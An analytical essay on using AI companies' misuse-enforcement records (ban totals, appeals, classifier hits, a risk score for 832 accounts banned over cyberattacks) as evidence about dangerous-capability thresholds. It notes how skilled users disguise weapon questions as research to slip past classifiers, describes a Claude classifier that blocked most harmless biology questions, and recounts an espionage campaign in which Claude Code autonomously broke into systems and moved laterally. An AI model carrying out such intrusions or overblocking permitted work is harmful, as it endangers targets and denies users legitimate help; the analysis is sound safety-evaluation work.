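# Using records of AI misuse as evidence about dangerous-capability thresholds

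## Rule violations and capability thresholds: what each team measures

Each company that develops large AI models has a usage policy, a set of rules on what customers may not do with its models. A trust-and-safety team detects violations and responds by warning users, blocking requests or closing accounts. Its records of this work are called enforcement data. Another team, often called the preparedness team, judges whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Both teams study the same models and sometimes the same users, but it is not obvious that enforcement data can help show whether a model has reached a threshold.

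In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had blocked multiple accounts whose activity could support the development of biological weapons, as McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. For the trust-and-safety team, each case is nearly complete once it has identified the violation and closed the account. The preparedness team would still want to know what the person was trying to make, how much they already knew, whether Claude's answers were correct, and whether the person would have got equally far with a search engine. The ban alone shows only that someone tried, which is useful for estimating how often people make such attempts. It doesn't show how dangerous the model is, because people can make the same attempts with a model that is useless for the purpose.

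### From a suspicious exchange to a closed account

Detection usually starts with a classifier, an automated filter that marks exchanges as possible violations. In the public history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a design it planned in October 2024. One set of classifiers reads the user's input and the model's output in real time and updates its score as the model writes. Slower classifiers check exchanges afterwards. In one version of the plan, a small model that needs little compute scans the content and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model, which analyses it in detail. Human reviewers handle edge cases that need judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union, lists a similar mix of classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations.

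A classifier hit is therefore only grounds for suspicion. The reviewer who reads the exchange may find that the user is a toxicology student or a novelist and dismiss the hit. If the reviewer still suspects misuse, investigators may look at the account's wider activity, and a threat intelligence team may study the user in depth and try to link other accounts to the same person. The company then acts, and the options in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) include blocking the request, cutting off a user or a whole organisation, banning them permanently and alerting law enforcement.

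The case record typically includes a reason code, a short label for the rule that the user broke, such as "biological weapons" or "fraud". These codes make cases easy to count, but they don't record the user's skill or the quality of the model's answers. Those details are found only if a reviewer wrote them down and someone later looks for them.

### How a company judges a threshold

Preparedness teams begin with a threat model, a description of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. They use it to determine which abilities they need to test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which covers catastrophic risks, considers individuals or small groups with modest resources who want to commit mass murder. It assesses whether a model could make such novices as capable as experts at producing a known chemical or biological weapon.

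OpenAI uses two kinds of test. Automated evaluations have preset score levels that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. "Deep dives" are slower and more expensive. In these, specialists try to extract dangerous help from the model, outside evaluators examine it, or volunteers attempt tasks in a real laboratory. For its capability evaluations, OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate everything a determined adversary could get out of it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which makes a recommendation to OpenAI's top management. The panel considers the test scores but isn't bound by them, and the framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

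The capability thresholds are fairly specific. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In OpenAI's short definition, High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones.

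| Threshold | What a model at the threshold can do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential and deploy them |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | Stand in for the scarce experts whose absence now keeps well-resourced teams from developing new weapons of this kind |
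| OpenAI: High, biology and chemistry | Give novices with a basic relevant background meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, towards creating known threats |
| OpenAI: Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment attached, complete the full production cycle of a biological threat without human help |
| OpenAI: High, cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets |
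| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold concerns events on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic has in mind a team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but that would need to recruit one of a few hundred world-class specialists if it didn't have the model's help. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to match the threat model more closely, and the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) covers the change.

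A company usually judges whether a model meets a capability threshold before release, and enforcement data starts to accumulate afterwards. OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra followed this order. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published by OpenAI on 7 August 2026, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability after a few days of internal evaluations, together with expert assessments. Astra was still unreleased, so OpenAI had no customer bans or classifier hits to consult. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold, and published that finding in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

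OpenAI applied version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, to Astra. A successor is likely, since OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework so that monitoring, alignment and security measures work together across training and deployment.

### Uplift and the bioweapons planning trial

The thresholds for known weapons depend on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other tools available to them. Each person's outcome is observed either with the model or without it, never both, so researchers compare groups. If people with the model score *a* on average and people without it score *b*, uplift is *a* − *b* as a difference, or *a*/*b* as a ratio.

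Anthropic's February report describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group could use the internet but none of Anthropic's models, and the test group had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants using Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, scored 63% (± 13 points), against 25% for the control group. Anthropic gives the ratio as 2.53, below the 2.8 it had set as indicating a need for its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards. Participants using the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times the control score.

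With the control group at 25%, a ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, so Opus 4 fell seven points short. The margin of error is wider than that. Scores between 50% and 76% correspond to ratios between 2.0 and about 3.0, a range that contains the threshold. (This is a rough calculation, since Anthropic does not define the ± in its table and gives no margin for the control group.)

The ratio also depends on how well people do without the model. If the control group had scored 40%, the ratio would have been only 2.5 even with a perfect plan from every Claude user, so no model could have reached the threshold. The scores also measure only the quality of a written plan. Every participant ran into critical failures, and a plan that fails at one essential step produces no weapon, however well it scores on the rest of the rubric.

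On the ratio alone, Opus 4 stayed below the threshold. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway because its test was whether it could rule out the need for stronger safeguards. It was comfortable doing so for Sonnet 4, but no longer for Opus 4. The ASL-3 safeguards include real-time classifiers, vetting of users who want exemptions from the classifiers, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and stronger protection against model theft.

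Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience reached a similar conclusion after probing Opus 4 for three days. They noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, along with critical errors that would still make many attackers fail. Anthropic also gives reasons for distrusting any single score. It does not know how skilled real attackers would be, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge (the practical ability to turn theory into results in the lab) matters, and the tests use safer stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

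OpenAI follows a similar rule. It reports in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The rule is defensible as a precaution, and it makes enforcement data more useful for showing that a model may have crossed a threshold than for ruling that out. One well-documented case of a model giving a novice decisive help would make it hard to keep ruling a threshold out. A long period without such a case is much weaker evidence of safety, because the company sees only the cases it detects. Estimating how much weaker would take a formal method of weighing evidence.

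Evidence from use is still worth having because it can cover models that controlled trials have not. Since Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 safeguards for every model of similar or greater general capability. It compares models using automated tests and reserves the expensive uplift trials for weaker models whose status is in doubt. It did not repeat the planning trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, and reported the Opus 4 result instead. The best controlled measurement was therefore of an older model than the one that most needed assessing, while customers were already using the newer model and the trust-and-safety team was already collecting data on them.

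### Reopening a judgement after release

Several provisions of OpenAI's framework could make use of misuse records. The company treats any one-time test of capability as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use and misuse. It reviews its list of tracked risks "periodically or when we learn significant new information". If it finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it commits to checking the information and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient. An urgent change in its understanding of a model's safety can go to the Safety Advisory Group on a fast track. In a footnote, the company calls past deployment "an important source of information about existing risks" but cautions that a company may need safeguards against harms that have never happened.

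The most direct of these provisions concerns safeguards. A wave of successful jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer requests its safeguards should stop) would clearly trigger a review of those safeguards. OpenAI has no equivalent rule that a particular kind of misuse finding triggers a reassessment of what the model can do. The *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to one by including post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for OpenAI's risk assessments. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI also promises to update its published report if the basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined", and gives a serious incident as one example.

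Anthropic works mainly on a schedule, publishing a risk report every three to six months. The report covers capability tests and, as appropriate, "other evidence we considered in assessing the level of risk", which can include enforcement data. Between reports, the policy requires a fresh analysis when Anthropic releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of its finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Misuse is not part of either trigger. Anthropic refers to threat intelligence as a means of "continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks", which again is a question about safeguards. The policy does not prevent Anthropic from acting sooner, but Anthropic has not committed to doing so.

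### Four mismatches

Enforcement data have four recurring problems as evidence about capability thresholds: they count different units from threshold assessments, lack a comparison without AI, include only the misuse that was detected, and use categories that do not match those of the thresholds.

Trust-and-safety teams count accounts, exchanges and bans, whereas a threshold is a property of a model. One person can open many accounts, and one test OpenAI suggests for its safeguards is to see how many accounts a hired attacker can create without detection. Several people can also share an account. An account does not correspond to a single model either. In February 2026 Anthropic was offering Claude Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 safeguards and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with lighter ones. A user banned for asking about weapons could have been using either, so a ban total that omits the model combines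 evidence about systems of different strength. The threshold depends on how much help one person could get with a weapon, and even an exact count of the people who want that help would not measure it.

Unlike the planning trial, a banned account has no control group to show what the user could have done without Claude. If a user obtained a correct laboratory procedure from Claude, the transcript could be identical whether the uplift was large or close to zero. The uplift was close to zero if the user could have found the procedure in a textbook that afternoon, but it may have been large if they had already spent months failing to find it.

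The right baseline for comparison is also unclear. OpenAI measures High biological capability against the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023, while its planning trial used internet access without Claude. A real user in 2026 could also turn to a rival company's chatbot. Safeguards make test results and misuse records harder to compare, because testers remove the safeguards that customers encounter. A refusal is evidence that the safeguard worked, but it doesn't measure the model's underlying ability. Exchanges in which a jailbreak succeeded most resemble test conditions, and companies work hardest to prevent them.

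Enforcement data covers only the misuse that a company noticed. Detection is difficult partly because serious misuse can be a tiny share of all exchanges. Suppose ten in every million exchanges are serious attempts at a weapon, and a classifier catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging one in a thousand harmless exchanges. It will flag about 1,009 exchanges per million, of which nine, or less than 1%, are real attempts. Human reviewers can weed out many of the false alarms, but they cannot recover the attempt that the classifier missed, and there is little reason to think that missed attempts resemble the ones it caught. A funded team with PhD-level biologists, the kind of group in Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, is better placed than a novice to phrase its questions as ordinary research.

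The filters change as well. Anthropic's 2024 plan was to update its classifiers regularly with what it learned from monitoring and outside testing, so a rise in hits could reflect a better filter as easily as more misuse. Filters can also be turned off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) says the company disclosed in an August 2026 report that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges over 11 months. In the same report, the company downgraded its own February verdict. Because the classifiers were off, the lack of hits from those exchanges is no evidence about what the contractors asked.

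Usage policies and capability thresholds use different categories because companies write the policies to cover everything they want to forbid and the thresholds to cover a few catastrophic risks. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with cyberattacks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, on the reasoning that knowledge speeds up their development most, while access to materials is the main obstacle to nuclear and radiological ones. It has no cyber threshold, so a ban over a cyberattack would correspond to a threshold at OpenAI but not at Anthropic. OpenAI studies nuclear and radiological risks without setting a threshold for them, and it removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025.

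An enforcement category and a capability threshold may have the same name but cover different things. A reason code for biological weapons could cover both a crude question about poisoning one person and a sustained effort to obtain a pathogen that might start a pandemic, and a table of bans by category would count each as one ban. Anthropic's February threat model prioritizes biological threats with pandemic potential, so the preparedness team would care a great deal about the second user and hardly at all about the first.

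## Anthropic's ban totals: what 11.4 million closed accounts can show

Twice a year, Anthropic posts the total number of accounts it has banned, without a breakdown by category, on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. It also posts the number of appeals and the number of bans it reversed. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, the first period in the series, and 690,000 for the first half of 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, a nearly eightfold increase.

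| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 11% |

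The last total spread widely in China in October 2026, when developers there were complaining about a wave of bans. In *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), the technology outlet 新智元 called the number outrageous. It calculated that Anthropic had closed more than 60,000 accounts a day and rejected about nine appeals in ten, and concluded that the company would rather ban many innocent users than miss a guilty one.

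We can't tell from the appeal figures whether that is true. Only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, and a user who did nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than a spammer with spare accounts. If Anthropic decided every appeal correctly and all the unappealed bans were justified, it wrongly banned 42,000 accounts, or 0.4% of the total. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million. The success rate of appeals roughly tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, judged appeals more generously, or closed more accounts for reasons that users could easily disprove.

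In April 2026, Anthropic's automated safeguards wrongly suspended more than 60 accounts at one company, the Argentine fintech firm Belo, according to the OECD incident entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026). Anthropic doesn't explain whether a suspension like this counts as a ban, or whether reversing it would count as one overturned ban or more than 60.

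### How the description of the count changed

In both 2025 editions of the Hub page, Anthropic wrote that it might act if a user "has violated our Usage Policy". In January 2026 it added violations of its consumer or commercial terms of service and of its Supported Region Policy, which restricts where people may use Claude. It kept the wider wording in July.

The sentence describes when Anthropic may act, and no edition defines which actions enter the total. The new wording could mean that Anthropic began counting more kinds of action, or it could describe more fully what Anthropic had always counted. It makes comparisons with the two earlier totals unreliable, but it can't by itself explain the jump in 2026, because Anthropic published both the 1.45 million and the 11.4 million with the same wording.

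Anthropic's help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and violating the terms of service. Someone who signed up from an unsupported location may never have sent Claude a message, so a ban on that ground alone is no evidence of dangerous use. The grounds can coincide with something more worrying, as when Anthropic banned accounts for regional evasion during biology research. The total may also miss a person who asks one dangerous question and leaves, because the first ground refers to repeated violations.

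Anthropic's child-safety figures, on the same page, show more clearly how a change of method can affect a count. They cover what the company sends to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse. The figure was 421 for the second half of 2024, then 613, 5,005 and 15,079 in the next three periods. In the first two periods, Anthropic described only hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with those of known abuse images. In the third, it added classifiers, and the figure was about eight times the previous one. In the fourth, it changed the unit from "pieces of content" to "reports", so the last two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

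The July 2026 edition also splits the child-safety total by detection method, but it gives no such breakdown for the ban total. Hash matching produced 12,614 reports, a new classifier for previously unknown images produced 2,018, and other concerns such as grooming accounted for 193. These add up to 14,825, which leaves 254 reports unexplained. The classifier contributed only about 13% of the latest total, which rules it out as the main explanation. It remains unclear why there were so many hash matches.

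### What could have moved the total

A simple formula shows why one number can't reveal its own cause. Let *N* be the number of people using Claude, *v* the share of them who break a rule, *d* the share of rule-breakers whom Anthropic catches, and *a* the average number of accounts it closes for each person caught. Then

bans = *N* × *v* × *d* × *a*.

An eightfold rise in bans could come from eight times as many users with nothing else changed, or equally from a doubling of users, of the detection rate and of accounts per person, with the same share of people breaking the rules. Anthropic publishes the ban total but none of these four figures.

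The most basic omission is the number of users. For the European Union, Anthropic gives only a ceiling: its average monthly users over the six months to October 2025 were "well below" 45 million, the level at which stricter EU rules apply. *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an amended share-offering document put revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier. Growth on that scale makes a large rise in bans less surprising, but revenue is a poor substitute for a count of users, because a free account that Anthropic closes on its first day counts as a ban without ever bringing in revenue.

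According to the same filing, customers whom Anthropic identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. This estimate gives more weight to customers who spend more, whereas the ban total counts every account equally. Neither figure shows what share of users broke any rule, or a rule about weapons in particular.

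Anthropic also expanded its systems for detecting violations in August and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The expansion came after the period covered by the 11.4 million bans, so it did not affect that total, but it will make the next one harder to interpret. The company also warned that finding violations takes time. A user who broke the rules in May may not be banned until September, so a rise in bans in the later period could partly reflect earlier behaviour.

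Anthropic also warned investors that users can return through replacement accounts, so one person may add several bans to the total. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* defines users to include both people with their own accounts and the end users of other companies' products built on Claude. Closing one such company's account could cut off thousands of people but add only one ban to the total.

Anthropic widened its rules during the series. In September 2025 it barred Chinese-run companies and organisations from its services, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025); companies based in China were already excluded. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* describes a revised usage policy that took effect on 15 September, with changes for "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. Either change could put previously compliant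 users in violation even if their behaviour stayed the same. By October 2026 Anthropic had also prohibited abuse and cruelty towards Claude, as 新智元 noted.

The published totals are therefore compatible with more misuse per user, with the same amount, and even with less.

### The European report

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), an overview published under the EU's law on how online services moderate content, describes the company's classifiers but doesn't contain the missing breakdown. Figures go in separate templates that the European Commission requires.

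Those templates are designed to record reasons. Mercedes-Benz's *Transparency reports MBI 2026* (2026) has separate codes for "geographical requirements" and "age-specific restrictions" in its category for breaches of a platform's own terms. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026) separates action against illegal content from action under the company's own terms, and includes a table for appeals and repeat offenders. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, publishes a short table of reasons in which terrorism has a count of 16 and a share of 15%.

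Even a complete template from Anthropic couldn't explain the 11.4 million, because the European report covers May to December 2025 and ends the day before that count begins. It also covers only the EU and the Claude.ai features that fall under the law. Combining it with the half-yearly totals would be risky even for the months they share. Google's *EU DSA Report*, for example, cautions that the figures Google publishes voluntarily on government requests aren't necessarily comparable with the mandatory ones, because the methods differ.

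### Classifier hits and the base rate

Classifier hits are harder still to interpret. Even with ten serious attempts in every million exchanges, as in the earlier example, less than 1% of hits were real, and the danger may be much rarer than that. Consider a hypothetical company that handles 100 million exchanges, 10 of which are truly dangerous. Its filter catches 95% of the dangerous exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The expected numbers are:

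- true hits: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false hits: 99,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

The company gets 9 or 10 true hits and about 100,000 false ones, so any single hit has roughly one chance in 10,500 of being real. The odds are this low because the base rate, the share of everything the filter examines that is dangerous, is one in ten million.

It follows that the number of hits depends almost entirely on how the filter treats harmless exchanges. The next table varies the hypothetical case.

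| Hypothetical case | Dangerous exchanges | Harmless exchanges flagged | True hits | All hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 100,009 |
| Danger doubles | 20 | 0.1% | 19 | 100,019 |
| Filter becomes slightly stricter | 10 | 0.11% | 9.5 | 110,009 |
| Danger triples, filter becomes much narrower | 30 | 0.015% | 28.5 | 15,028 |

When the number of dangerous exchanges doubles, the count rises by about 0.01%. Nobody would notice, because chance alone would typically move the number of false hits by about 300 (the square root of 100,000, if the filter's errors are independent). Raising the filter's setting from 0.1% to just 0.11% adds 10,000 hits. The number of dangerous exchanges would have to rise from 10 to more than 10,000 to add as many. In the last row, the number of dangerous exchanges triples while the count falls by 85%.

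Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost every biology question, including many that were very likely harmless. The system passes blocked questions to a less capable model, a handoff Anthropic calls a fallback. In August 2026 the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in tests. Anyone using fallbacks to measure biological danger would have seen the measure fall sharply, even though the model and its users were the same.

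Anthropic accepted the early false alarms deliberately. It reasoned that people who want to do harm can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and that blocking some harmless questions was better than missing a catastrophic one. That is a sensible way to run a safeguard, but it makes the hits a worse measure of danger, because a more cautious company counts more harmless exchanges.

Anthropic's review of the 133 million contractor exchanges that had run without bioweapon classifiers shows how badly an accurate count of flagged transcripts can overstate misuse. Constantin reports that Claude Sonnet 5 examined every message from the human side and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately play the attacker. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse,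 only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. The review is reassuring about the transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged, but it can't show how many dangerous ones the model missed.

### What the counts are good for

Publishing ban totals and hit counts still makes a company accountable for its enforcement. Without the half-yearly series, nobody outside Anthropic could have seen that successful appeals rose from 1,700 to 42,000 and asked why. A company can also use the counts to estimate its workload. At five minutes each, the 100,000 hits in the hypothetical case would take more than 8,000 hours to review, or about four years for one full-time reviewer. The company has to plan for those hours whether or not the hits are dangerous. Anthropic's 398,000 actual appeals came to about 2,200 a day.

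Counts can also show a trend within one category if the rule, the detection method and the unit stay the same and someone divides the count by the amount of use. Among Anthropic's figures, hash matches for known abuse images come closest to meeting these conditions, although the databases of known images can grow. Detailed case studies contain information that the totals lack, but they can't show such a trend and are of little use for estimating how common any kind of misuse is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cautions that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity the company has found.

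### Breakdowns that would make them more informative

The most obvious improvement is to divide bans by reason, separating location, payment and contract breaches from attempts at serious harm. Anthropic would need a rule for accounts that fit several reasons. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company's definition of a distillation attack, the unauthorised collection of a model's outputs to train another model. By that definition, attackers both evade controls such as regional restrictions and violate the usage policy, so one account could be counted under either reason. Publishing a main reason and any secondary ones would solve this.

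Each total also needs a denominator, such as the number of active accounts or exchanges, and an estimate of how many separate people or groups held the banned accounts. When a company changes a rule or a filter, it could apply the old and new versions to the same month of traffic and publish both totals, so that readers could see how much of a rise came from the change. Publishing the two totals would reveal little that helps people evade detection, although publishing detailed filter settings might.

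For fairly common harms, a company can estimate rates by sampling conversations instead of counting bans. Anthropic sampled about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations to study "disempowerment", meaning conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Classifiers graded each conversation from none to severe. AllMind's summary, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, reports severe distortion of a user's sense of reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Unlike the ban totals, this result has a denominator and a severity scale. But the method fails for very rare dangers. At the hypothetical rate of 10 in 100 million, a sample of 1.5 million would contain 0.15 dangerous conversations on average, so most samples would contain none.

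For rare dangers, a company should therefore count cases at each stage of review. For biological weapons, it could report how many hits its filter produced, how many a person examined, how many still seemed serious afterward, and how many separate people were responsible. Grading the confirmed cases is feasible on a modest scale, since 832 accounts banned over cyberattacks already have a risk score. A preparedness team would also want to know which model each person used and whether it answered or refused. Anthropic already gives some of this information in its September 2026 case studies, where it notes that only one case, of illicit distillation, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. Reporting the model used in every confirmed biology case would show whether serious users were reaching the models closest to a threshold.

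## A risk score for 832 accounts banned over cyberattacks

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company closed between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. It lists the attack techniques that each user sought help with and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is designed to show defenders which cases deserve attention first, whereas a preparedness team would need to learn from it how much the model can do for an attacker.

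### From closed accounts to a list of techniques

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. The 832 are only some of the accounts it banned over cyberattacks that year. Guru and colleagues chose those whose records were detailed enough to show how the user worked, so the sample probably over-represents people who used Claude heavily. It therefore can't show how common any kind of attack is among Claude's users, or even among the users Anthropic bans.

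The researchers summarized each account's activity, picked out the methods described in the summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave. The catalogue groups techniques by tactic. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as entering a network or avoiding detection, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Across the 832 accounts, the researchers made 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques (including sub-techniques). The median account used 16 techniques.

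Each of these observations can be anything from a program that nobody ran to a live theft of passwords. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's annual study of data breaches, analyses 793 accounts from the first eleven months of the same data. Some account users had Claude write code for a technique, while others had Claude carry out the technique.

Most users wanted help with preparation. Malware development appeared in 560 accounts (67%), and users of 84% of accounts sought help with avoiding detection. Users of only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for "lateral movement", which means moving from one machine to others inside a victim's network.

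### Adding instead of multiplying

Guru and colleagues call their scale the AI Risk Enablement Score. It has three components, and the total places an account in one of four tiers: low, medium, high or critical.

| Component | Maximum points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear harmful intent, technical skill, threat intelligence about the user, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | The model's capacity to enable the harm requested, and an interface that can automate actions |
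| Impact | 30 | Scores from safety classifiers, and investigators' judgement of the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any of them is missing. Guru and colleagues add them instead. They give the example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working attack program that could spread between computers. Multiplication gives this case a risk of zero because the user has no harmful intent, even though the model has supplied a dangerous tool. Addition gives it a score above zero.

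The next table applies both methods to invented accounts. The last column is 100 times the product of the three components, each divided by its maximum.

| Hypothetical account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who makes an attack tool by accident | 0 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 0 |
| Malware writer with no known victim | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| User with moderate signs of everything | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 9 |
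| Established gang with serious victims | 30 | 30 | 25 | 85 | 61 |

Multiplication would hide the first two accounts from investigators. Addition also has a drawback, because it gives the novice and the moderate user the same total of 45 for quite different reasons. Guru and colleagues intend their scores to measure how concerning a case is, and accept that the scores are "not predictions" of whether an attack will succeed.

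Combining the components into one score is a bigger problem for judging a threshold, because only the vulnerability component deals mainly with the model, and it supplies at most 35 of the 100 points. In the table, the novice and the gang get equally useful help from the model, scored at 30 points each, but their totals are 40 points apart. A preparedness team would learn more from the three component scores than from their sum.

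Researchers still multiply factors when they want to estimate damage. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about nine cyberattack scenarios, models expected annual damage as the number of attacks per year, times the probability that an attack succeeds, times the damage per successful attack. If criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success causes $50,000 in damage, the expected annual damage is $1 million. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage triples to $3 million.

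That tripling is much closer to what a preparedness team wants to know, but the inputs are hard to obtain. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine security experts estimated AI's effects on the quantities in one such model in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Their estimates varied especially widely for quantities such as the number of attackers and how often each one attempts an attack. Anthropic's records could help show which techniques attackers use, but not how many attackers there are, because nobody knows what share of them Anthropic detects.

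### What the scores showed

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Nearly all of the increase was a shift from low to medium risk. Verizon reports that less than 1% of its 793 accounts, or at most seven, were high or critical risk.

The number of techniques an attacker used and the attacker's technical skill are two common ways of judging attackers, but both were poor guides to the risk score. Their correlations with it were *r* = 0.27 and 0.28 respectively, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures shows that each could account for only 7% to 8% of the variation in scores. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

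Technical skill is part of the score, so Guru and colleagues removed it before calculating its correlation with the rest of the score. Leaving skill out barely changed the ranking of the accounts, and the top six stayed in the same order.

The weak link with skill could be a sign of uplift. If Claude supplies abilities that its users lack, beginners can attempt what once required an expert, and skill should matter less. But the link would also be weak if beginners asked for advanced help and then failed to use it, or if the skill grades were inaccurate. Claude assigned those grades from the users' prompts and use of tools, and an experienced attacker may still write short, careless prompts.

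Lateral movement was the best single marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for all 832. Guru and colleagues conclude that the most worrying users are those who use Claude inside a live network, not only to prepare. That is plausible, but the scoring method may have produced part of the gap. The researchers also score techniques, and lateral movement is among those they give the highest risk weight. They tested for this kind of circularity with technical skill but don't report doing so for techniques.

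The result for interfaces is harder to explain. People who used only the chat interface had risk profiles statistically indistinguishable from the others, even though the score gives the most points for using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the API, through which other software uses Claude. Either the choice of interface adds few points to the total, or the chat users scored higher on something else.

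### The espionage campaign that scored 100

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a state-sponsored espionage campaign, which it calls GTG-1002. The attackers connected Claude Code to freely available security-testing tools and used it to run most of the operation. Claude surveyed the targets' systems, broke into some of them, collected credentials and moved on to other machines, choosing its next step without waiting for an operator. People set the direction and controlled the final download of stolen data. The campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

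One account received the maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, much like dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

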